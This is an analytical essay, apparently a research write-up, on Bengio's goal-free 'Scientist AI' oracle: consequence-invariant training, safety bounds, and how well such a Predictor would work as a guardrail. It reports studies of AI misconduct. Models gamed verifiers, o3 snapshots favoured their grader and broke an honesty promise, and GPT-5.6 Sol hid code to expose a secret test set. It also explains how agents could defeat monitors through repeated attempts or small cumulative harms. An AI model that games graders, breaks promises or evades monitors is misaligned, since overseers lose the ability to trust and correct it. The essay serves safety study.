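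The 2026 paper also lacks a finished algorithm for contextualising the data, though it gives requirements for doing so. Someone still has to write software that can identify, across trillions of words, who is speaking, what they are claiming and whether the claim counts as a measurement. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to release such a pipeline soon.

Another possible difficulty, which Bengio (2025) raised in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is that the meaning of the intermediate statements might drift during training. (ELK is the problem of eliciting what an AI actually believes.) "This therapy works" could come to mean "most psychologists would say this therapy works", and the system would then present the conventional opinion as the truth. The 2026 paper argues that a distorted meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, translations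 and contradicting claims, and so would lower the system's accuracy. This seems likely for well-documented subjects, but less so where nearly all the sources share the same mistake, because the distorted meaning may then fit them very well. The paper proposes testing for drift by asking the same question in both formats and checking that the answers differ when they should.

### Experiments and tools

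Branwen's argument that a system does better when it chooses its own experiments applies to the Scientist AI too. A system that only reads also can't intervene to separate causes from coincidences. When Wiblin raised the worry about experiments, Bengio replied that making the best prediction from the available information and finding the best way to get more information are separate problems. A good predictor also helps with the second problem.

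The standard measure is *information gain*, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty. If $H$ is the uncertainty about a question in bits, the gain is

$$H(\text{before}) - \mathbb{E}[H(\text{after})],$$

where the second term is an average over the possible results. Take the blood-pressure drug with a 0.3 chance of success, and two laboratory tests that cost the same. Test A comes out positive for 80% of drugs that work and 20% of drugs that don't. For test B, the figures are 60% and 40%. Test A has an expected gain of 0.24 bits and test B only 0.02, so the company should run test A. Every number in this calculation is a probability that the Predictor could supply, and nothing in it requires the Predictor to want anything.

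This is a more precise version of Karnofsky's suggestion that a tool can simply print out which data to collect. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to search engines, databases, simulations and program execution. Either people or separate code that people can audit would decide when to use a tool. The results would reach the Predictor only as extra context for the current question, and new documents would go through contextualisation first. If a learned component chooses the tools, it must be judged by whether it improves predictions from the fixed data, not by its effects in the world.

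The reply is a good answer to the claim that an oracle can't benefit from experiments at all. It also partly answers the point about causes, since the training data would include published trials and other people's interventions. But it leaves three things unproved.

Choosing one test is much easier than planning a research programme. With 100 possible tests at each of 10 stages, there are $10^{20}$ sequences. A test that reveals little by itself may also be essential for interpreting a later one. An agent with a lot of practice develops a sense of which plans are worth considering. The audited code would have to use the Predictor's estimates to search for plans, and nobody has shown how well that would work.

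The Predictor also can't learn by trial and error. Bengio and colleagues say that training it on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressures they want to exclude. It can learn from other agents' records, but these may not contain the mistakes it would make itself, just as records of human Go games lacked the positions that AlphaGo reached in self-play. As a practical example, Wiblin pointed out that very knowledgeable models once struggled to use a web page and needed a lot of extra training to learn. Bengio thinks recorded examples would be enough to teach such skills. That is plausible for web pages, where developers can collect millions of examples, but less so for a new laboratory technique.

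The system would add new results to its long-term knowledge only when its builders retrain or fine-tune it. This delay would matter most in a project where each day's results change the next day's questions. Bengio hopes to borrow solutions from research on continual learning, which aims to let models absorb new information as it arrives. The 2026 paper leaves the design of a Scientist AI with tools to future work, so there is no system yet to test any of this on.

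### Predictions that change the outcome

Another objection is that a predictor that ignores its own influence will predict badly. A published election forecast, for example, can change the vote, an effect researchers call *performative prediction*. Suppose a candidate has a 0.3 chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, but some voters prefer to back the likely winner, so publishing a forecast of $q$ changes the chance to $0.2 + 0.5q$. A predictor that ignored this effect would publish 0.3, and the real chance would become 0.35. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.4.

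The Scientist AI would take its influence into account without trying to use it. The Predictor learns to answer questions of the form "if the system published 0.4, how likely would the candidate be to win?", treating the published number as something set from outside. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, then looks for a forecast that satisfies

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)),$$

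where $\tilde{Q}$ is the published forecast and "do" means that somebody sets its value. In the example, the Scaffold could start at 0.3, get 0.35, ask again with 0.35, get 0.375, and soon arrive close to 0.4. This takes a few extra queries but loses no accuracy.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. Suppose voters followed the forecast, so that publishing any number below 50% gave a candidate a 10% chance of winning and publishing any higher number gave a 90% chance. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be correct, and choosing between them would practically decide the election. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the Bengio design moves this choice from the Predictor to the Scaffold, which must follow rules that people wrote in advance and can audit, such as preferring the forecast that does less harm. If voters instead turned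 against whoever was ahead, there might be no correct forecast to publish, even for an agent. The Scaffold would then publish the one with the smallest error.

So the objection fails against the 2026 design in principle. In practice, the Predictor needs data on how people react to its forecasts, and at first there will be none. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding artificial examples to the training data. Real reactions can be added for a later version, but the current version can't learn from them, so an agent that adjusts to its audience might do better for a while. This hardly matters for most scientific questions, since a forecast can't change whether a theorem is true or what a compound does to blood pressure.

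### Planned tests and results so far

The small models that LawZero plans to train from scratch won't compete with the best systems, but they allow a like-for-like comparison with ordinary models. Fine-tuning a larger model is much cheaper and produces a more capable system. Bengio would perhaps start from a base model rather than one trained with reinforcement learning. He hopes to show that deceptive behaviour falls as fine-tuning continues while capability stays the same. The mathematical safety guarantee would no longer apply, because it assumes training from scratch, but he thinks the result would probably be fine anyway.

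Capability has already proved difficult to measure. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the open models his team tried do worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop after Scientist AI training might therefore mean that the method damages reasoning, or only that the model has lost some test-specific habits. Researchers could check by fine-tuning a second copy on unrelated text for the same length of time and comparing the drops in score.

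New questions would also help. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) collects laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and hides each outcome until a model has committed to a prediction. A model can't have memorised those outcomes, and predicting experiments is close to what the Scientist AI is for. Refusals complicate the comparison, though, because two of the thirteen model set-ups refused most tasks on safety grounds, leaving only 28 that all thirteen completed. A Scientist AI that withholds dangerous answers could have the same problem, so a fair test of its ability would need the Predictor's answers from before the safety check.

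The choice of comparison model matters even more. Beating a base model of the same size would be an achievement for a Scientist AI, but it would not refute premise 2. To do that, the Scientist AI would have to match a model trained on similar data and then with reinforcement learning, using the same total computation for training and answering. A success with small models might also not hold at larger scales, since Shen and colleagues found in their chess experiment that the best share of computation for reinforcement learning grew with the total.

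LawZero appears to have published no capability results for the Scientist AI by December 2026. Its research page listed none in late November, but the page also omitted the 2026 theory paper, so it may have been out of date. Wiblin doubted that the design would be more capable, because if it were, companies would presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies were short of attention and had not yet seen his mathematics. Both the companies' lack of interest and a theoretical argument that nobody has tested at scale are weak evidence. Premise 2 is more likely true than not for questions that need long reasoning, but a single good experiment with small models could change that assessment considerably.

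## Which kinds of reinforcement learning would cost an oracle its safety?

If no other training produces equally good answers, an oracle's builders could still use reinforcement learning, provided they find a kind that doesn't create goals. According to premise 3, no such kind exists. Bengio seemed to agree when he showed his slide describing reinforcement learning as evil, but his 2026 paper rules out only rewards that induce a preference for future states of the world. Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends on the kind of reward and on exactly what the paper forbids.

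### What consequence-invariance forbids

Bengio and colleagues require *consequence-invariance*, which means that training may not favour or penalise a Predictor for what its answers cause once people use them. The requirement covers the score that training optimises, the rule that updates the network, and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. The Predictor can still learn about consequences. If someone asks how likely a bank run would be after a gloomy forecast, training may penalise the Predictor for giving a wrong probability but not for causing a bank run.

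The rule about saved versions is easy to overlook. Suppose a company trains ten versions of an oracle on old elections, publishes their forecasts of new elections for a year, and keeps the version with the best Brier score. None of the ten has learned anything from its published forecasts, but the company has still selected for their effects. Take the earlier candidate whose chance of winning is $0.2 + 0.5q$ if the oracle publishes a forecast of $q$. The expected score is

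$$(q - 0.2 - 0.5q)^2 + (0.2 + 0.5q)(0.8 - 0.5q) = 0.2 + 0.1q.$$

Lower scores are better, so the best forecast to publish is 0. This forecast is inaccurate, because the candidate still wins a fifth of the time, but it scores 0.20 on average, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 0.4. It scores better because it discourages the candidate's voters, which makes the election easier to predict. When the forecasts are about past elections, they can't change the results, so the same scoring rule rewards accuracy.

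The formal definition uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle $\sigma$ swaps possible worlds with one another in a way that leaves the past alone and keeps all the probabilities they had before any data came in. $\sigma Q$ is the Predictor that answers every question as $Q$ would answer the shuffled question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q) \quad\text{and}\quad M(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = M(Q \to Q'),$$

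where $J$ is the training loss (a measure of error, so lower is better) and $M(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that a training step turns the Predictor $Q$ into the Predictor $Q'$. If two futures are interchangeable as far as the past can tell, training must not prefer a Predictor that helps to bring about one of them to its mirror image that helps to bring about the other.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right each turn. The oracle publishes a probability that the marker will move right, and any value between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-fulfilling. An oracle with a goal could steer the marker to +10 by publishing 3/4 whenever it is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. A Predictor that is itself consequence-invariant couldn't do this, because if it pushes right from +5, it must push left equally hard from −5. It could still pull the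 marker to 0 from both sides, because swapping left and right leaves that target unchanged.

So the symmetry protects only against goals that treat interchangeable futures differently. It is also hard to verify from outside, and a half-trained network will make lopsided mistakes anyway, so the requirement applies to the training and not to each Predictor it produces. It is still unclear how closely the formal definition matches the requirement in words.

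### The safety bound

Training that never rewards consequences could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The 2026 theorem limits the chance of this. Its designers first pick a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and add a guardrail, a check that estimates how much each answer would raise the risk of that harm and withholds the answer above a set threshold. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with never answering. Then, at every step of training,

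$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both definitions sort all possible Predictors into bands, each containing Predictors with about the same training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times as common, the bound would be 1 and would provide no guarantee.

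The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands can't exceed that bound either. Showing that the product is small is harder, and nobody can calculate either factor directly.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to let through 100 harmful turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They give this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that never learned that slow manipulation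 harms people might make all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million had that gap, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least $10^{-6}$.

The argument depends more on the assumption that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. Networks that can write a working program are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training reliably finds them because the loss guides it to them. The rarity of dangerous Predictors is therefore little protection if something in training favours them. Consequence-invariance is supposed to ensure that nothing favours them directly, but they might share some feature that training favours for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that this effect should be modest. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses, which could refute the claim but not prove it.

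A reward for consequences would remove the reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, because training would search for the very coordinated patterns that rarely arise by chance. The theorem would no longer be evidence that a system trained this way is safe, though this doesn't prove that the system is dangerous.

### Reward and likelihood on one question

With a fixed answer key, reinforcement learning is surprisingly close to ordinary prediction. Suppose a model reads a question $x$, writes some reasoning $z$ with probability $\pi(z \mid x)$, and then gives the known right answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, z)$. Its overall chance of giving the right answer is

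$$P = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

If the reward is 1 for $y$ and 0 for anything else, $P$ is also the expected reward. A developer who prefers prediction can maximise $\log P$ instead, the log-probability of the right answer, which is the same kind of score as in pre-training. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P.$$

The gradient $\nabla$ is the direction in which training adjusts the network. Because $P$ is positive, training on reward and training on likelihood adjust the network in the same direction on this question. They also reinforce the same reasoning. Suppose the model uses a sound method 10% of the time and gets the right answer with it 90% of the time. The rest of the time it guesses, and 1% of its guesses are right. The sound method contributes 0.09 to $P$ and guessing contributes 0.009, so both kinds of training reinforce lucky guesses a little but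 give the sound method ten times as much weight.

The two objectives differ in how they weight questions. Likelihood multiplies the reward gradient by $1/P$, which is 100 for a question with $P = 0.01$ and 2 for a question with $P = 0.5$. The harder question's weight relative to the easier one is therefore 50 times what it is under reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which increases that relative weight by a factor of only about five.

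These weights affect what the model learns. Suppose 100 past drugs looked identical on paper, and 60 of them failed. If the model answers "fail" with probability $P$, its expected reward is $0.6P + 0.4(1 - P)$, which is highest at $P = 1$. The average log-likelihood, $0.6 \log P + 0.4 \log(1 - P)$, is highest at $P = 0.6$. Training on the reward therefore teaches the model to always give the likelier answer, whereas training on likelihood teaches it the 60% failure rate. Bengio and colleagues also require the Bayesian posterior to be the only optimum of the training objective. A plain reward for correctness would fail that requirement even if it satisfied consequence-invariance.

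On any one question, rewarding right answers from a fixed key and training written reasoning by likelihood push the model in the same direction. Anyone who thinks the reward creates goals should therefore also worry about the likelihood training, so the line between safe and unsafe training isn't simply between reinforcement learning and everything else.

But the identity assumes that the checker accepts only the right answer. If the checker also accepts some wrong outputs, the reward favours those too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes this in problems where the task is to find the logical rule behind a set of examples. The checker tested only whether an answer sorted the examples correctly, and the trained models stopped inferring rules and listed the label of each example instead.

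In a task with many steps, $y$ may be an event in the world, such as "the customer renews", instead of an answer in a file. The equation still holds, but raising $P$ now means making the event happen.

The identity also doesn't describe what changes inside the network. A model can become more likely to give the right answer about a drug because it understands the chemistry better, or because it is better at guessing what the person who wrote the answer key wanted. Both would raise $P$, but they could lead to very different answers on questions without a key.

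### From fixed answers to live feedback

Training set-ups differ in how much of the world lies between an answer and its score. They run roughly in this order:

| Training set-up | What decides the score | How a wrong or harmful answer could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting fixed text | The recorded words | The text contains the same mistake |
| Reward for matching past answers | An answer key | Lucky guesses, errors that cancel out |
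| Reward from a program | Tests or a proof checker | Gaps in the checker |
| Reward for human approval | A rater's opinion | Flattery, unjustified confidence |
| Reward for long tasks with tools | The final state of a computer system | Tampering with files or tests |
| Reward from deployment | What users and markets do next | Changing people's behaviour |

Consequence-invariance clearly allows the first set-up and excludes the last. Bengio and colleagues also object to rewards for human approval. Their definition seems to allow rewards based on past answers, where the score depends only on the model and a fixed dataset. Their argument does not cover a Predictor that gets feedback from interacting with the world.

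The order doesn't depend on whether the events being predicted are past or future. In one forecasting study, the model was trained only on market questions that resolved after it had made its attempts. As long as nobody acts on these practice forecasts, they can't change the results, and the training is about as harmless as training on old elections.

In an online discussion of Bengio's 2025 proposal, one supporter defended a similar ordering. He thought training that scored outcomes was more likely to produce a dangerous agent, and that the risk grew if the outcomes took longer to arrive, came with tighter feedback and depended on more of the world. His most dangerous example was a system trained for years on a company's share price while making many decisions a second. He put today's reinforcement learning for language models many steps lower, and training that scores only the outputs themselves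 at the bottom.

A critic accepted that this was a spectrum but thought the proposal divided it too sharply. For example, a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it rates highest. He also expected the proposed safeguards to fail at superhuman ability. The supporter replied that an agent picks its outputs to cause a certain outcome, even when people try to prevent it, whereas an oracle's answer doesn't depend on what people will do with it. This reply handles the chess example well, since the program won't change its ratings to make someone lose. It is less reassuring if people ask an oracle for code to run a robot and install whatever it writes.

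Another participant pointed out that weaker training may need more compute. Moving down the spectrum should reduce the agency that a given amount of training produces, but it may also reduce useful abilities, such as finding a cure for cancer. A developer that needs a certain level of ability to compete or satisfy a customer then has to train for longer, which may bring back some agency. With invented numbers, training that produces a tenth of the agency per unit of compute but needs 20 times the compute would produce twice as much agency. He added that nobody would feel safer if developers gave up training and drew random networks until one predicted well.

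Nobody has measured agency per unit of compute, so the effect may be small or decisive. It is mainly a problem for methods that need more *training*. Sampling a finished base model many times uses more compute without changing the model, although picking the sample people like best would again select for approval.

### Evidence on reward-seeking

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to help will act the same whenever the grader rewards helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two aims by changing what a model believed about its grader.

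They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader likes one style of programming and users like the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is the share of programs in the first style, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader likes it, users don't}) - R(\text{users like it, grader doesn't}).$$

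A positive gap means that the model's answers favor the grader's preferences over users'. The documents need to give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because a model that learns only the grader's may answer as if users shared them.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and those three against one another, over three harmless choices of style. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew against all three rivals from the first snapshot to the last. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become better at absorbing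 documents.

A further experiment replaced the harmless style choices with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to complete its job. When the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time and the early snapshot 40%. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted finished tasks, the rates were 9% and 24%. A test using only the second set of documents would have made the late snapshot look much more honest than the early one.

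The 87% figure is not an estimate for released products, which do have safety training. The late snapshot also broke its promise about that often before it saw any documents, so the documents about honesty caused most of the change. But the experiment shows that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it thinks the grader wants, and that this dependence can grow during reinforcement learning.

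The effect varies a lot between models. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by vigji (2026), found no such effect in a version of the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after training with verifiable rewards. About three more weeks of that training did change a 32-billion-weight version of Olmo in a related way, making it mention roughly twice as often that somebody might be testing it.

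Cheating outside such experiments supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by the independent evaluator METR, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the contents of a secret test set. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

### Why a habit spreads

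Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. As a simplified example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 1% of its attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training makes both kinds of attempt more common in proportion to their success, the odds of thinking about the grader rise by a fifth per round. After 25 rounds, the model thinks about its grader in about half of its attempts. If both kinds succeed equally often, the share stays at 1%.

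In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, training on more varied tasks also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it emerge even if it is very rare at the start. With 100 equally common kinds of task, a general habit of working out what the grader rewards gets 100 times as much practice as a trick that helps with only one kind.

This suggests that an oracle's builder could use rewards more safely by training only on questions with exact, correct answer keys. With such a key, a model gains little by thinking about the grader as well as the question. It gains more when the grader has gaps, unstated preferences or opinions that differ from the truth. This restriction should therefore reduce reward-seeking, but it also leaves out most of the open-ended work where people want good answers.

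A comment on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* proposes rewarding a good result only if the reasoning behind it was also acceptable. This might discourage some cheating. But something has to judge the reasoning, and the model could learn to satisfy that judge instead of reasoning acceptably.

### Distillation

Distillation is hard to place in this order. The student model trains on fixed text with no reward, which puts its training in the first row of the table. But if the teacher was trained by reinforcement learning, its rewards shaped that text. The student's training can therefore be formally consequence-invariant even though the student picks up habits the teacher learned from consequences.

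Højmark and colleagues showed that a model can learn to favour its grader without receiving rewards, when they built models with known loyalties to check their method. They told gpt-oss-120b to serve the grader in tasks where several parties wanted different things, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the reasoning rewritten so that pleasing the grader looked like the model's own aim, and trained a copy of the model to imitate the result. On short programming problems outside this training, the copy sided with the grader over users by 81 percentage points on one style choice. The unmodified model already leaned towards the grader, but much less.

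This was a deliberate attempt to pass on a motive, so ordinary distillation will probably pass on less. Keeping only the teacher's correct answers would reduce errors but do little against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker also answers correctly when it expects someone to check. The Scientist AI has a better defence in principle, because it would record that the teacher *said* something and try to explain why, instead of learning to say the same. Distillation into an ordinary oracle lacks this protection and ranks with the teacher's training, or perhaps a little lower.

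### Calibration and honesty

Rewards can also make an oracle less useful without giving it any goals. As the example of the 100 drugs showed, a reward for correctness alone teaches a model to commit to the more likely answer. Models trained with verifiable rewards tend to decline fewer questions and express more confidence, although similar problems can appear after training on long worked examples or human preferences.

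A reward based on a proper scoring rule, one on which the true probability scores best on average, can correct this. Let the model give an answer and a confidence $q$, let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and pay a reward of $c - (q - c)^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)\right] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The model maximizes its average reward by stating confidence $q = p$. That reward is $p^2$, so the model still gains by being right more often. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model says 70%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. Training on resolved questions has improved calibration in practice, as with the small forecasting model that Afifi and colleagues trained on Polymarket questions.

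This is probably the most attractive kind of reward for an oracle, provided its answers can't affect the outcomes. If it were used on live elections, it would bring back the incentive to publish a forecast of 0. It also teaches a model how likely the grader is to mark an answer as right, which equals the probability that the answer is right only if the grader is reliable.

Developers can also reward honesty more directly. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, and the models improved on several tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 training steps, but got much weaker results with other models. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make models less honest. However, a reward-seeker would also do well on such tests. Researchers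 would need a method like Højmark and colleagues' to tell whether the truthfulness depends on whether a grader rewards it.

### Single questions

An oracle that answers one question and then stops has fewer opportunities to cheat than an agent, because it can't edit its tests or break a promise about a tool. But it can still give whichever answer is likely to score best. Højmark and colleagues found one of their clearest increases in this behavior on a set of short Python problems that the model answered in a single turn. The increase was smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises, where the model worked as an agent. Limiting a model to single answers therefore doesn't remove the habit once training has produced it.

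Their result doesn't show that training on single questions would *teach* the habit, because o3's snapshots came from a production run for a general reasoning model. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle this. It would start from a base model trained on clean data, train one copy only on single questions with exact answer keys and another on long tasks with tools, and test both for reward-seeking before and after. The lack of an effect in Olmo is mildly encouraging, but it comes from one small project on one model.

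Premise 3 is unproven and probably too strong as a claim about all outcome-based reinforcement learning. It is well supported for rewards from deployment, and fairly well supported for human approval and long tasks with imperfect graders. Both the mathematics and the selection argument suggest that the danger is much smaller for exact answers to fixed questions. A builder who accepts that danger could get many of the gains in competition mathematics, where reinforcement learning has helped most. But the case for the Scientist AI's safety wouldn't apply to the resulting oracle, because the argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on an objective that rewards only agreement with the Bayesian posterior.

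## How good must a goal-free answerer be for the jobs proposed for it?

An oracle trained without outcome-based reinforcement learning will probably give worse answers to some hard questions. This weakness could hardly matter in one job and make the oracle useless in another. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for such an oracle: checking the actions of AI agents, helping scientists, and helping researchers design more advanced AI safely. In 2026, Bengio added a more ambitious one, an agent built around the Predictor.

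### Checking another system's actions

As a guardrail, the Predictor would stand between an agent and the world. When the agent proposes an action, such as running a program or sending a payment, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm with the action, $p_1$, and without it, $p_0$. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the two on a log-odds scale. Ordinary code blocks the action if

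$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha,$$

where people choose the threshold $\alpha$. The same rule covers the Predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives it a 55% chance of working, but also estimates that releasing this number has a 30% chance of leading to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

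This rule requires estimates of small probabilities to be accurate in relative terms. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in 10,000 adds about 4.6 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 1% to 50%. A guardrail that estimates one in a million when the true probability is one in 10,000 is off by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which would barely affect its Brier score, but it has missed a hundredfold increase in risk. A model's general test scores are therefore little help in predicting how good a guardrail it would make.

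A guardrail has to be better than the monitors companies already use, or at least catch some of what they miss. It doesn't have to match the agent at the agent's own work. Bengio described two kinds of existing monitor to 80,000 Hours. One is a small network trained on examples of harm, which a smarter agent might defeat. The other is a full-sized language model, which may be clever enough but was trained the same way as the agent and might be dishonest. He compared the second kind to a prison guard whom the prisoners can corrupt.

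Bengio thinks the Predictor would need less compute as a guardrail than as an agent, because predicting harm is a more specialised task. This is plausible for harms that are easy to recognise. A model can predict that a command would delete a hospital's records without being able to write the software that stores them. It is less plausible when judging an action takes the same knowledge as planning it. For example, if an agent writes code for training the next generation of AI, detecting a hidden flaw in that code requires understanding it very well. The specialisation argument is therefore weakest for a use of untrusted agents that Bengio considers among the most dangerous.

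Wiblin estimated that if the guardrail had to match the agent, developers would need twice the compute, because they would have to build two models instead of one. Bengio called this roughly right. But a company that uses a full-sized language model as its monitor already needs a similar amount of extra compute. Developers could also share a guardrail. Ten developers with one agent each would then train 11 models in total instead of ten, although each would still need compute to run the guardrail on its own agent's actions.

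### Misses and false alarms

To see how good a guardrail would need to be, suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | 90% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Share of blocked actions that are harmful | 0.9% | 1.0% |

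Better detection cuts the misses from ten to one but hardly changes the work of the people who run the system, because about 99 of every 100 alarms are false in both cases. Spending five minutes checking each blocked action would take about 840 hours. A company may well switch off a guardrail that interrupts its work 10,000 times, even if the guardrail catches nearly everything. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

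A weaker Predictor may err mainly by raising false alarms. The design estimates how reliable each answer is, and the guardrail can reject any action whose safety is uncertain. The 2025 version would also block an action that broke the safety rules under even one plausible interpretation. Both measures let fewer harmful actions through but block more harmless ones, and a weaker Predictor will be uncertain more often. A bank might accept extra false alarms on large transfers, but a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands an hour would not.

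A guardrail could also be useful without being the best monitor available. When Wiblin spoke to Bengio, he understood that Anthropic had decided to let its Mythos model monitor itself, because no other model was as clever. He thought a much less intelligent guardrail might still help, because it would have been trained very differently and would be less likely to take the agent's side. Bengio agreed. Suppose the company in the example has a monitor with 90% detection and adds a guardrail that catches 70% of harmful actions. If the two make their mistakes independently, the guardrail catches seven of the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed. But if it also has a 1% false alarm rate, the number of harmless actions blocked nearly doubles, to about 19,900. And if both systems learned from similar text and tend to miss the same actions, the guardrail will catch fewer than seven.

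All these figures assume that harmful actions are mistakes. An agent trying to cause harm could choose actions that the guardrail misjudges, and the detection rate for those could be far below 90%. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained by reinforcement learning might learn to anticipate the guardrail, especially if it has seen which actions the guardrail rejected. He said that "the scenario of a completely adversarial case is hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

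Even an agent that can't predict the guardrail's mistakes can keep trying. If each harmful attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 22 attempts succeeds is 90%. With 99% detection, it is 20%. If the operators shut the agent down after its first blocked action, its chance of getting anything harmful through would fall to 10%, or 1% with 99% detection, because its first attempt would have to pass. But they can't shut it down after every alarm if 99% of alarms are false. A low false alarm rate is therefore important for security as well as convenience.

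Harm can also build up from actions that look acceptable one at a time. If each of 1,000 actions adds only 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, all of them may pass the guardrail, but together they add 10, which would raise a probability of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a total risk budget, with each approved action using up part of it. The budget works only if the guardrail can measure very small risks reliably, which again favours a strong Predictor.

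Their rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is usually true when the guardrail withholds an answer, but not when the agent is driving a car. Somebody has to provide a cautious fallback, such as slowing down and pulling over, and the guardrail has to be right about when to use it.

A guardrail meant to catch an honest agent's mistakes would probably still be useful with a large capability penalty, such as being a year or two behind the frontier, if it didn't raise too many false alarms. Against an agent that is looking for gaps in the guardrail, even a small penalty may be too much. LawZero plans to start by fine-tuning an existing open model into a guardrail. Bengio expects this to reduce the risks only to some extent, which seems about right.

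### Helping with research

An oracle used as a research aid doesn't have to outwit an agent, but it faces more competition. Scientists can already put their questions to models trained by reinforcement learning, so they need a reason to switch to an oracle. The example questions in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), include whether a spacecraft will reach orbit and whether a drug will treat a lung disease.

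The extra compute would rarely matter here. A company deciding whether to spend $100 million on a trial cares a great deal about whether the forecast is right, but not about whether it costs $1 or $50. A research aid can therefore still be useful if each answer costs much more, but how much lower the quality can be depends on how users check the answers and how much a mistake would harm them.

In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can often confirm the answer. Users then have little reason to care whether the model was honest or well calibrated, so they will choose whichever model solves more problems. This puts an oracle at a disadvantage, because reinforcement learning has helped most in these subjects.

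Calibration is worth more when nobody can check the answer before acting on it. Imagine two answerers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The first answerer is right on 800 and always claims to be 99% sure. The second is right on only 750, but it divides its answers into two groups. It gives 500 of them a probability of 95%, and 475 of these are right. It gives the other 500 a probability of 55%, and 275 of these are right. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses $c$ units. A user who acts on everything the first answerer says gets

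$$800 - 200c,$$

while a user who acts only on the second answerer's confident answers gets

$$475 - 25c.$$

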